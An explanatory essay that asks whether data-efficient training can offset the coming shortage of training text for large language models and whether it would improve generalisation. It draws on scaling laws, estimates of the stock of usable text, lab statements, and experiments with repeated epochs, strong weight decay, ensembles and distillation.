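# Can data-efficient training overcome the shortage of AI training data, and would it remove the limits on generalisation?

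## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a type of program called a neural network that learns from text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, the network works through trillions of words and learns to predict how each passage continues. Later stages turn this predictor into an assistant or an agent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that these later stages mostly harness intelligence that pre-training has already produced.

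Pre-training requires a great deal of text, and the computing power AI companies use for it has grown much faster than the supply of text. Data-efficient training refers to methods that help models learn more from each example. Some researchers hope these methods will keep AI progress going when fresh text runs out. Some also expect that a model that learns from less data will cope better with situations unlike its training, where current models fall well short of people. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the other.

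### Pre-training and held-out loss

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the network has learned spelling, grammar and many facts, because these improve its predictions.

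Loss measures how bad the guesses are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave the right token a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss. Some researchers quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

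A network can lower its loss on its training text by memorising it. Researchers therefore set aside some text from the same source and measure the network's loss on that text, known as the held-out loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Its held-out loss fell at first and then rose, which is called overfitting. When a model sees every token only once, the distinction between training loss and held-out loss hardly matters, because each token is new when the model predicts it.

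Some labs also use held-out loss to track their own progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's internal figures for 13 models, all tested on one fixed set of held-out material from the company's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. So prediction is improving quickly, at least on that code. We can't tell from the trend alone how much of the gain came from more data, more computing power or better methods.

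### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model, the amount of its data or the computing power that went into it. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

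L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and it corresponds to the entropy, or built-in unpredictability, of the text. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited sample. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

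Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the same team built to test it. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a lab with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger network only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and the amount of text should increase in equal proportion. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model that used the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens.

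The constants are estimates, and one set has already needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph, refitted the equation and got noticeably different values. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The values also depend on the kind of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same equation to models trained on programming code and got a far lower floor.

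| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, general text | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same data refitted | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2085.4 | 0.37 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code*, programming code | 0.22 | 534.4 | 0.49 | 76.1 | 0.30 |

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97. The floor accounts for 1.82 of this, and the penalties for limited model size and limited data add about 0.08 each. Models are trained on so much text because the data penalty shrinks slowly as text is added. Doubling the training text would remove only 22% of the penalty, and halving the penalty would take between six and seven times as much text.

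Extra parameters cannot fully make up for missing text, because the size penalty and the data penalty add separately. Dwarkesh Patel works out the consequence in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If a model starts with the best balance between size and data and its size then grows without limit, the size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can grow by that amount without raising the loss. This cuts the text needed by a factor of roughly ten with the original constants, or about seven with the refitted ones. Within this formula, any larger saving requires a change in the learning method that makes B smaller or b larger.

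Researchers often express such a saving as a data-efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more data a baseline method would need to match the new one. For example, a method with a multiplier of 5 can match the baseline's performance on five billion tokens using only one billion.

The formula assumes that every token is new, as Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) point out in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, so it gives no direct guidance on training on repeated text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more, sometimes 2,000 tokens per parameter according to Kim and colleagues. The shape of the curve is also open to doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that general-purpose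 regression methods fit the Chinchilla data better than the Chinchilla equation does, and *Scaling Laws for Code* got a slightly better fit from a rival equation whose loss floor is zero. The law is good enough for defining terms and making rough estimates, but extrapolating it by several orders of magnitude is risky.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting data-efficient training to widen what models can do runs as follows.

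1. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, are running short of useful data.
2. They will therefore adopt data-efficient methods.
3. These methods will work at frontier scale.
4. A learner that needs less data also generalises further.

If all four premises hold, the present limits on how well models generalise would disappear. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, described those limits on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, 2025), saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The argument needs every premise, and each can be true while the next is false. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together only about a 41% chance.

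Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power spent on pre-training quadruples. A lab short of data might turn to data-efficient methods, but it could also pay for new data. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Patel points out that wasteful training can still be good business, since a lab pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that a new company, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180 million to build AI that needs far less data, though this is weak evidence about what the established labs will do.

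Labs might also adopt the methods and find that they disappoint at full size. Kim and colleagues report a multiplier of 5.17, but they measured it on 200 million tokens, at least 50,000 times fewer than a frontier model is trained on. They predict from fitted curves that the advantage will persist with more data. But when Qin and colleagues repeated or paraphrased a fixed body of text to train models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, the benefit levelled off as the amount of repeated or paraphrased text grew. Larger models also gained less from the exchange of computing power for data. These models were small too, so neither result settles what would happen at the frontier.

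The least secure step in the argument is from needing less data to generalising further. A model with a multiplier of 5 reaches the same held-out loss as the baseline with a fifth of the text, but it could still be no better than the baseline at anything unlike that text. Some writers expect the two abilities to improve together. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls weak sample efficiency (another name for poor data efficiency) and weak generalisation "likely intertwined", because both leave a model weak wherever data is scarce. That is a reason to expect the two weaknesses to appear in the same places, but it does not establish that curing one would cure the other. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) goes further and proposes a mechanism, in which a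 vastly oversized network trained with a high learning rate and strong regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) might tip over into "true generalization". Its author calls the proposal speculative and rates it unlikely.

### Three meanings of generalisation

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "generalisation" for at least three abilities.

The narrowest sense of generalisation is a lower loss on unseen text of the same kind as the training text. A student who works through ten years of past exam papers and then does well on this year's, with the same examiners and syllabus, has generalised in this sense. Machine-learning researchers would call this year's exam in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training material. Held-out loss measures exactly this ability, and so do the scaling laws and multipliers based on it.

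A second ability is learning a new skill from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas developers of self-driving cars have needed far more driving data. Here the learner does get training in the new skill, and the question is how much it needs. Language models have a limited version of this ability, called in-context learning. They can pick up a task from examples in the prompt (the text a user supplies) without any change to their parameters.

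The most demanding of these is performing well in an unfamiliar domain with no new training. The material is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in some way that matters from what the learner has met before. A person can usually renew a parking permit on a council website they have never seen, on the first visit. *OpenAI's answer to Gemini 3*, an issue of the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, says that a model pre-trained on the public web still struggles to use simple websites reliably.

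The second and third abilities are easy to confuse, but board games illustrate the difference. Forethought observes that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, yet AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that mastered chess, can also master Go if it trains on Go. Similarly, a physicist cannot practise medicine without training, though the brain that learned physics could have learned medicine. A highly data-efficient learner might therefore be excellent at learning new subjects but incompetent in each one until it had studied it a little.

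This makes the four-premise argument look weaker. Most of the measured gains in data efficiency are gains in held-out loss, which is generalisation in the narrowest sense. The limits that Sutskever and others complain about are mostly limits on generalisation in the other two senses. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that improving held-out loss also improves generalisation in those senses.

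### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

"Short of data" is also ambiguous. Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A lab lacks quantity when it wants more of what it already has, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia. It lacks quality when its data teaches the right skills but demonstrates them poorly. For example, it may have muddled answers to hard mathematics problems, which step-by-step solutions by experts would fix. It lacks coverage when the knowledge or skill is missing from its data. Text from the web may contain thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built one, and it may contain almost nothing on how to run a particular factory machine.

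The Chinchilla formula directly includes only the quantity of data, because D is a count of tokens. Quality enters indirectly, through constants that change with the text, and coverage does not enter at all. If the training text contains nothing about the factory machine, held-out text from the same source will contain almost nothing about it either, so a model can reach a very low loss without having learned anything about the machine.

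Data-efficient training therefore directly addresses a shortage of quantity. Its value for filling gaps in coverage depends on which kind of generalisation it improves. A method that only lowers held-out loss does not fill the gap. If a method lets a model learn from few examples, a few recordings of the machine at work might be enough to fill it, but somebody would still have to make them. The recordings would be unnecessary only if the model performed well in unfamiliar domains without new training.

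## Are frontier labs short of data, and would they turn to data-efficient training?

The published models of 2026 are trained on only about a tenth of the usable public text, so most developers are not yet short of it. The few labs with the most computing power are probably much closer to using all of it, and could run out before 2030. Whether a shortage would push them towards data-efficient training depends largely on how its price compares with that of alternatives such as buying data, training on video or building a bigger model.

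### How much usable text is there?

The best-known estimate is from the research group Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The paper puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers will be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028.

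Villalobos and colleagues started with Google's index, which holds something like 250 billion web pages, averaging about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. Assuming roughly four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a raw stock of around 510 trillion tokens. Much of that text is low quality, and from experiments on filtering they judged that labs could train on between 10% and 40% of it without hurting performance. They then multiplied the remainder by two to five, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

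The 300 trillion figure counts repeated uses of the same tokens. Without repetition, only 60 to 150 trillion remain. The estimate therefore already assumes that labs use repetition, the simplest data-efficient method. Its adjustments cover quality and repetition but not permission to use the text. Every publisher that blocks crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, leaves labs with less data than the estimate implies.

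In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later moved the date to 2028, partly because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and scientific papers. This made the stock of good text about five times as large, and training on the same text repeatedly stretched it further. The 2022 forecast failed partly because developers learned to get more out of text they already had, which is some evidence that they will do so again.

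### How fast is demand growing?

At the growth rates Kim and colleagues cite, computing power is growing much faster than the supply of web text. Over four years, text growing at 3% a year increases by 13%, while computing power that quadruples every year increases 256-fold.

But this comparison overstates the shortage. Under the Chinchilla law, a lab with 256 times the computing power would scale up its model and its training text equally, so each would grow by the square root of 256, or 16 times. A lab that trains on 33 trillion tokens today would then want 528 trillion in four years, which is still more than the 340 trillion usable tokens the web might hold by then.

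Both growth rates are rough estimates. Villalobos and colleagues found conflicting evidence on how fast web text is growing. The average page and the number of internet users each grow by 2% to 4% a year, but Google's index seems to have barely grown in a decade. They settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year, and even 10% would add only 46% in four years. Epoch AI now estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, demand for text would rise 25-fold over four years, though electricity supply and chip production could slow that growth.

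The design of recent models adds to the demand for data. A dense network uses every parameter to process each token. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a small component picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. The amount of computation depends on the 49 billion active parameters, but the model can store what it learns in all 1.6 trillion.

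Sparsity therefore reduces the loss that comes from limited size without making each token more expensive to process. More of the remaining loss then comes from limited data, and the lab does better to spend its computation on extra tokens. The effect is simple to work out. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total is C = 6ND, where N now counts only active parameters. If the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is r, then N = D/r, and the ideal amount of text is

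D = √(rC/6)

The table applies this formula to three sizes of training run. Chinchilla's ratio was 20. A ratio of 40 is plausible for larger dense models, and 240 for a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters at a time, though both are extrapolations from much smaller experiments.

| Total operations | Tokens wanted, r = 20 | r = 40 | r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 58 trillion | 141 trillion |
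| 2 × 10^28 | 258 trillion | 365 trillion | 894 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 577 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

The top row is about the total that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The bottom row is the level that Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028, and the middle row is a more cautious guess for the same year. A very sparse model in the middle row would ideally be trained on about 900 trillion tokens. If the lab could find 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them from images, video and other non-text material, it would be short by a factor of 4.5. It could make up for the shortfall by making the model about twice as large as the ideal and training on the data about twice.

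With a ratio of 20, the same run would be short by a factor of only 1.3. So the size of the expected shortage depends heavily on how sparse future models are, and outsiders don't know how sparse even today's leading closed models are.

### How much text do current models use?

Developers of open models often publish their token counts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models and 32 trillion for the smaller. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model that is particularly strong in Korean, reports 12.5 trillion. That model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) can merge several words into one token, and its developers calculate that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with other tokenizers. Token counts are therefore only roughly comparable between models.

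These figures are below the earlier trend. Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate the largest dataset would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by 2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year since Llama 3.

At the slower rate, published datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2031. They would reach that size around the end of 2028 at 2.4-fold a year, and early in 2028 at the 3.7-fold rate that Epoch AI gives for language datasets in general. All three dates fall within the original window of 2026 to 2032, so the newer figures give little reason to abandon it.

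However, DeepSeek is a poor guide to the richest labs, because its larger model took only about 10^25 operations by the formula above, roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. A run the size of Grok 4's would ideally use between 41 and 141 trillion tokens, depending on sparsity. The upper figure is close to all the distinct usable text that Villalobos and colleagues' estimate implies. The leading closed labs do not publish their token counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they already train on that much text.

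### What do people at the labs say?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and members of the team that built it discussed the shortage of data on the company's podcast that April. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated extracts from the conversation, reports one of them saying that computing power was the main constraint up to GPT-4. Starting with GPT-4.5, "for some aspects of the data", the speaker said, "we are much more data bound". The phrase "some aspects" suggests that some kinds of data ran short before others.

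The team also expected to respond with better methods. One speaker predicted that labs would enter a stage of "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there". If such gains are independent, they multiply, so making up a 4.5-fold shortfall would take about 16 improvements of 10% or nine of 20%. This work would look like ordinary engineering from the outside, and the speaker did not compare it to anything as dramatic as a new learning algorithm.

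Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, disputes that the world is running out of training data. *Jeff Dean on AI's Future* (2026), a summary of his interview with Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, reports that he pointed to large untapped sources such as video, and to synthetic data, which models or programs generate. His other two reasons are data-efficient methods: making repeated passes over existing data and using algorithms that extract more from each example.

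Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that insufficient data would stall the scaling of AI at 10%. All of these people have a stake in the answer, because their companies need investors to believe that progress will continue. The OpenAI team's admission is the most informative of the three statements because it runs against the company's interest.

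### When does data-efficient training pay?

A data-efficient method usually needs less text but more computation. It saves money when the extra computation costs less than the text it replaces. For most of the past decade, computing power was scarce and extra text was nearly free, because a lab could download more of the web.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary training run uses 33 trillion tokens and costs $100 million in computation, and that a lab wants the result it would get from five times as much text. If the extra text is free, the lab can train the same model on all of it for $500 million. It could instead keep its 33 trillion tokens and use a method with a data-efficiency multiplier of 5 that needs 50 times the computation, for $5 billion. No lab would choose the second option while the web could still supply the extra text.

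The data-efficient method becomes cheaper once the missing 132 trillion tokens cost more than $4.5 billion, or about $34 per million tokens. New writing costs far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is a few thousand dollars per million tokens. Licences for existing archives presumably cost something between these two figures.

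So the economics favour data-efficient training once free text runs out, provided that it works at that scale and its computing costs are reasonable. But those costs are not fixed, because the gain depends on how much computation is used. Kim and colleagues' multiplier of 5.17 is an estimate of what their methods would achieve with unlimited computation, so any finite amount would achieve less.

Larger models can also make up for part of the data shortage. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them could substitute for about two more orders of magnitude of normal scaling. But larger models cost more per use. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. A data-efficient method that produces a very large model, or several models that run together, is also expensive to use unless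 the lab can compress the result into a smaller model.

### Buying data from experts

Labs are already paying for data that the web does not contain. In the essay *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that they spend roughly $7 billion a year on outside data suppliers and predicts that this will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. DePue also repeats a rumour that Mercor, a three-year-old company that hires experts to produce training data, has about $2 billion in revenue and a few million people under contract.

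In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay on AI's dependence on data, Dwarkesh Patel describes job listings for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for consultants to produce market research templates. For each skill, Patel says, at least hundreds of experts write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes.

This spending can't do much about a shortage in the quantity of data. Even at ordinary wages, $7 billion would buy only about two trillion tokens of new writing, or 6% of what DeepSeek used for one model, and experts charge much more. The money instead buys coverage and quality. It complements data-efficient pre-training as much as it competes with it, because a lab that pays a tax accountant for every example has an obvious reason to want to need fewer of them.

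DePue nevertheless thinks labs should plan on needing ever more data. DePue argues that research into learning methods is slow and unpredictable while the existing approach works, and that "even arbitrary data efficiency can't replace data that just doesn't exist". DePue wants an effort on the scale of the data-centre boom, beginning with a census of the data labs have and lack. Labs would predict what a 2030 model will still do badly and start collecting the relevant data now. They might license archives, buy whole companies, persuade firms to stop deleting their records, or even run businesses at a loss to get the data they generate.

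The point about missing data is sound for knowledge that nobody could work out from other sources, such as the quirks of one company's accounts system. It is weaker for skills that a good learner could pick up from a few examples, and DePue defers the full argument about data efficiency to a later essay. A reader who commented on the proposal argued that as private data becomes scarcer, the companies that hold it can bargain harder, and many will refuse to let a lab keep any of it. The reader suggests a model that learns on the job inside the customer's systems and passes nothing back to the lab. Such a model would need the ability to learn from little data, which DePue is reluctant to count on.

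Purchased data may also be hard to keep exclusive. Patel cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and thinks this is because rivals can query a model through its public interface and train on the answers. Rivals can't copy training techniques this way. If Patel is right, a lab that wants a lasting lead has a reason to invest in better learning methods rather than more data. DePue, by contrast, expects private data to become the main difference between labs. The two views are partly compatible, since a competitor can copy the skills a model displays but can't recover all the private records behind them.

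### Video, audio and private archives

Dean treats video as an obvious reserve of training data, but Villalobos and colleagues expected less from it. They estimated that the web's images amount to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of footage. That is about 1.4 million years of video. Yet adding all of it, and all the images, to the web's raw text would make the total only about four times as large. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would cover less than two years of growth.

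The token count for video and audio depends on how many tokens each second is converted into, so a model that took in more detail per second would have more tokens to train on. But more tokens of scenery might do little to help a model write software or draft a contract. A stronger reason to train on recordings is that they show how people repair engines, talk to patients and run machines, much of which is never written down. No estimate of the token stock measures this benefit.

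Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging services each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens of private text, and that using it along with the web would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that labs would be able to use it, because training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, the quality is probably low, and competing companies control the platforms.

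*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, is more optimistic, arguing that the problem is access to data that already exists. Models whose developers disclose the figure use a few hundred terabytes of training data, a tiny fraction of what the world stores. The essay proposes a government-backed programme to widen access, modelled on the one that created the forerunner of the internet. However, comparing storage volumes overstates what labs would gain. A terabyte of security footage or genetic sequences is no substitute for a terabyte of textbooks, and nobody has shown that most of the stored data would make a language model more capable.

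### Can labs afford to stay inefficient?

The best reason to doubt that labs will turn to data-efficient training is Patel's point that they can spread the cost of training over many uses. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would pay for that education, because it would produce one programmer who could work on one project at a time. But if a lab spends an extra $1 billion on data and training, and customers then use the model in 10 billion sessions, the inefficiency adds only 10 cents to the cost of each session.

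This argument works best for common tasks. Millions of people prepare spreadsheets, so a lab can pay for a huge number of spreadsheet examples and recover the money. It works badly for a task that only 50 people in the world perform, or one that changes every month, because the lab can't spread the cost over enough sessions. Patel accepts this limit, and considers software engineering one of the jobs that regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

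A lab that spreads its costs over many customers can afford to buy 100 examples where a person would need one, but spreading costs does not create another 600 trillion tokens of good text for a lab that cannot find them at any price. In pre-training, the incentive to use data efficiently therefore grows as the free supply runs out, however many customers a lab has.

Labs may also postpone the problem. According to Patel, they plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. A lab that believes this has little reason to invest in an unproven learning method now, although it would still adopt easy improvements of the kind the GPT-4.5 team described. This leaves room for newcomers such as Flapping Airplanes, whose backers are in effect betting that the large labs will start the harder research too late.

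## How much more can a model learn from the same text?

A model can learn a lot more from the same text, at least when the dataset is small. Training on a text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. By using strong regularisation and combining several models, researchers have matched results that would otherwise need about 4 to 13 times the data, depending on the method and the baseline. But the larger gains come from datasets of at most a few billion tokens. Achieving them also takes far more computation than ordinary training, and they may be smaller for frontier models, which are trained on much more text per parameter.

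### Training on the same text more than once

An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. A second epoch helps because training on a passage once changes the model's parameters only slightly, so one pass leaves much unlearned.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out how quickly the benefit of repeating text fades. In their largest comparison, they trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on a single pass over 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The final loss of the model trained on repeated text was only 0.5% higher.

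They summarised their results in a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimated R* at about 15. With that value, four epochs are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 epochs about 10.5 times as much. More epochs cannot raise this above 16 times.

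That ceiling varies between experiments. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to runs with at most 2.6 billion distinct tokens. They got an R* of only 4.4 for ordinary networks, which puts the ceiling at 5.4 times the distinct text. They raised R* to 6.9 with sparse training, which holds half of the network's connections at zero and keeps changing which ones.

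Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models on different amounts of fresh text and recorded the loss. They used these results to find how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as each run on repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. In models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

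Too much repetition can make a model worse. In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw the loss start to rise in some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, but their formula does not account for this. Repeating one chunk several times in a row before moving to the next also gave worse results than spreading the repeats out.

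Researchers disagree about how a lab with a fixed dataset should use extra computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing both model size and the number of epochs, with epochs growing slightly faster. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the formula and concludes that, beyond a certain amount of computation, a larger model with fewer epochs does better. Chai and Xiong recommend increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving. They predict that, with 500 million distinct tokens, this happens at only 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and that more computation then makes the model worse.

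### Stronger regularisation

Chai and Xiong's limit applies to one fixed training recipe. Kim and colleagues showed that changing the recipe can let much larger models benefit from the same text.

They used 200 million tokens, for which the Chinchilla rule would suggest a model of 10 million parameters. Because they wanted to know what a lab could achieve with unlimited computing power, they trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their standard recipe repeated the data, enlarged the model and left other settings at their usual values. At first both changes helped. But too many passes through the data led to overfitting, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one even after they tuned the number of passes for each. A network with seven parameters for every token can easily memorise its training text. The best loss they got this way was 3.75.

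The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training keeps pushing it back up, so the model tends to retain patterns that recur in many passages and lose the details of a single passage. The usual setting of 0.1 comes from earlier recipes for training on fresh text. Kim and colleagues found the best setting was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual amount, for their two largest. Qin and colleagues also found that more repetition calls for more weight decay, especially in small models.

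With this change, larger models were consistently better. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term approaches zero, so the estimated limit for a single model is a loss of 3.43. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of that limit, so a larger model would have lowered the loss only slightly.

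### Several models instead of one

To get below 3.43, Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. The models in such an ensemble differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they see the text. Yet three models of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues cite other researchers' theoretical explanation. Text often contains several clues to what comes next, and a single network tends to learn to use only one of them. Networks trained separately learn to use different clues, so averaging their outputs uses more of the clues in the text. Kim and colleagues also found that the best members for a large ensemble are slightly overfitted, which fits this explanation. They trained each member with twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as would be best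 for a single model of that size.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, also found that averaging several models delays overfitting on web text. Averaging could beat using a single wider or deeper model with the same total of parameters and training tokens. In a simplified mathematical model of training, they showed that as computing power grows and the data stays fixed, the number of models averaged should grow at least as fast as the training time of each.

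Kim and colleagues estimated how low an ensemble's loss could go if both the number of models in it and the size of each grew without limit. For each of four model sizes, they fitted a curve to the losses of ensembles of up to five models and estimated where it would level out. They then fitted a second curve through those four estimates, and it levelled out at a loss of 3.17.

### A multiplier of 5.17 or 3.75?

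Kim and colleagues also converted these losses into data-efficiency multipliers, with the standard recipe as the baseline.

| Recipe, 200 million tokens | Loss limit | Multiplier at the limit | Multiplier of the best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The standard recipe's "limit" is simply the best loss it reached, because larger models made it worse. Reaching 5.17 would take an infinite number of infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, and its multiplier was 3.75. (It is a coincidence that the standard recipe's loss is the same number.)

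They then asked whether the multiplier would hold with more data. They repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated limit stayed at least five times as data-efficient as the standard recipe throughout. For each recipe they also fitted a curve that relates loss to the amount of data. If the curves for the standard and improved recipes have the same floor E and the same exponent b, they are

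L_standard = E + A_standard/D^b

L_improved = E + A_improved/D^b

The multiplier m is the factor by which the standard recipe's data must grow to reach the same loss. At that point,

A_standard/(mD)^b = A_improved/D^b

The D^b cancels, which leaves

m = (A_standard/A_improved)^(1/b)

The amount of data no longer appears, so the multiplier is the same at every scale.

For example, suppose E is 1.90 and b is 0.23, close to the fitted values. With D in billions of tokens, setting A_standard to 1.278 and A_improved to 0.877 gives losses of 3.75 and 3.17 at 200 million tokens. The ratio of the two constants is 1.457, and raising it to the power 1/0.23 gives a multiplier of about 5.1. At 33 trillion tokens, the multiplier is still 5.1, but the improvement in loss has shrunk from 0.58 to 0.04.

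The result also depends on the floors and exponents being exactly equal, which the fits can't establish. The fitted exponents lay between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If both curves still pass through the measured losses at 200 million tokens, but the standard recipe has an exponent of 0.24 and the improved one 0.23, the multiplier at 33 trillion tokens falls to about 3. If the exponents are swapped, it rises to about 9. If the improved recipe had a floor of 1.96 and the standard one 1.89, the standard recipe would be better by that point.

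### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this compute through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, and the best single model of that size had 3.57. The new model reached 3.36, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the compute needed to run it.

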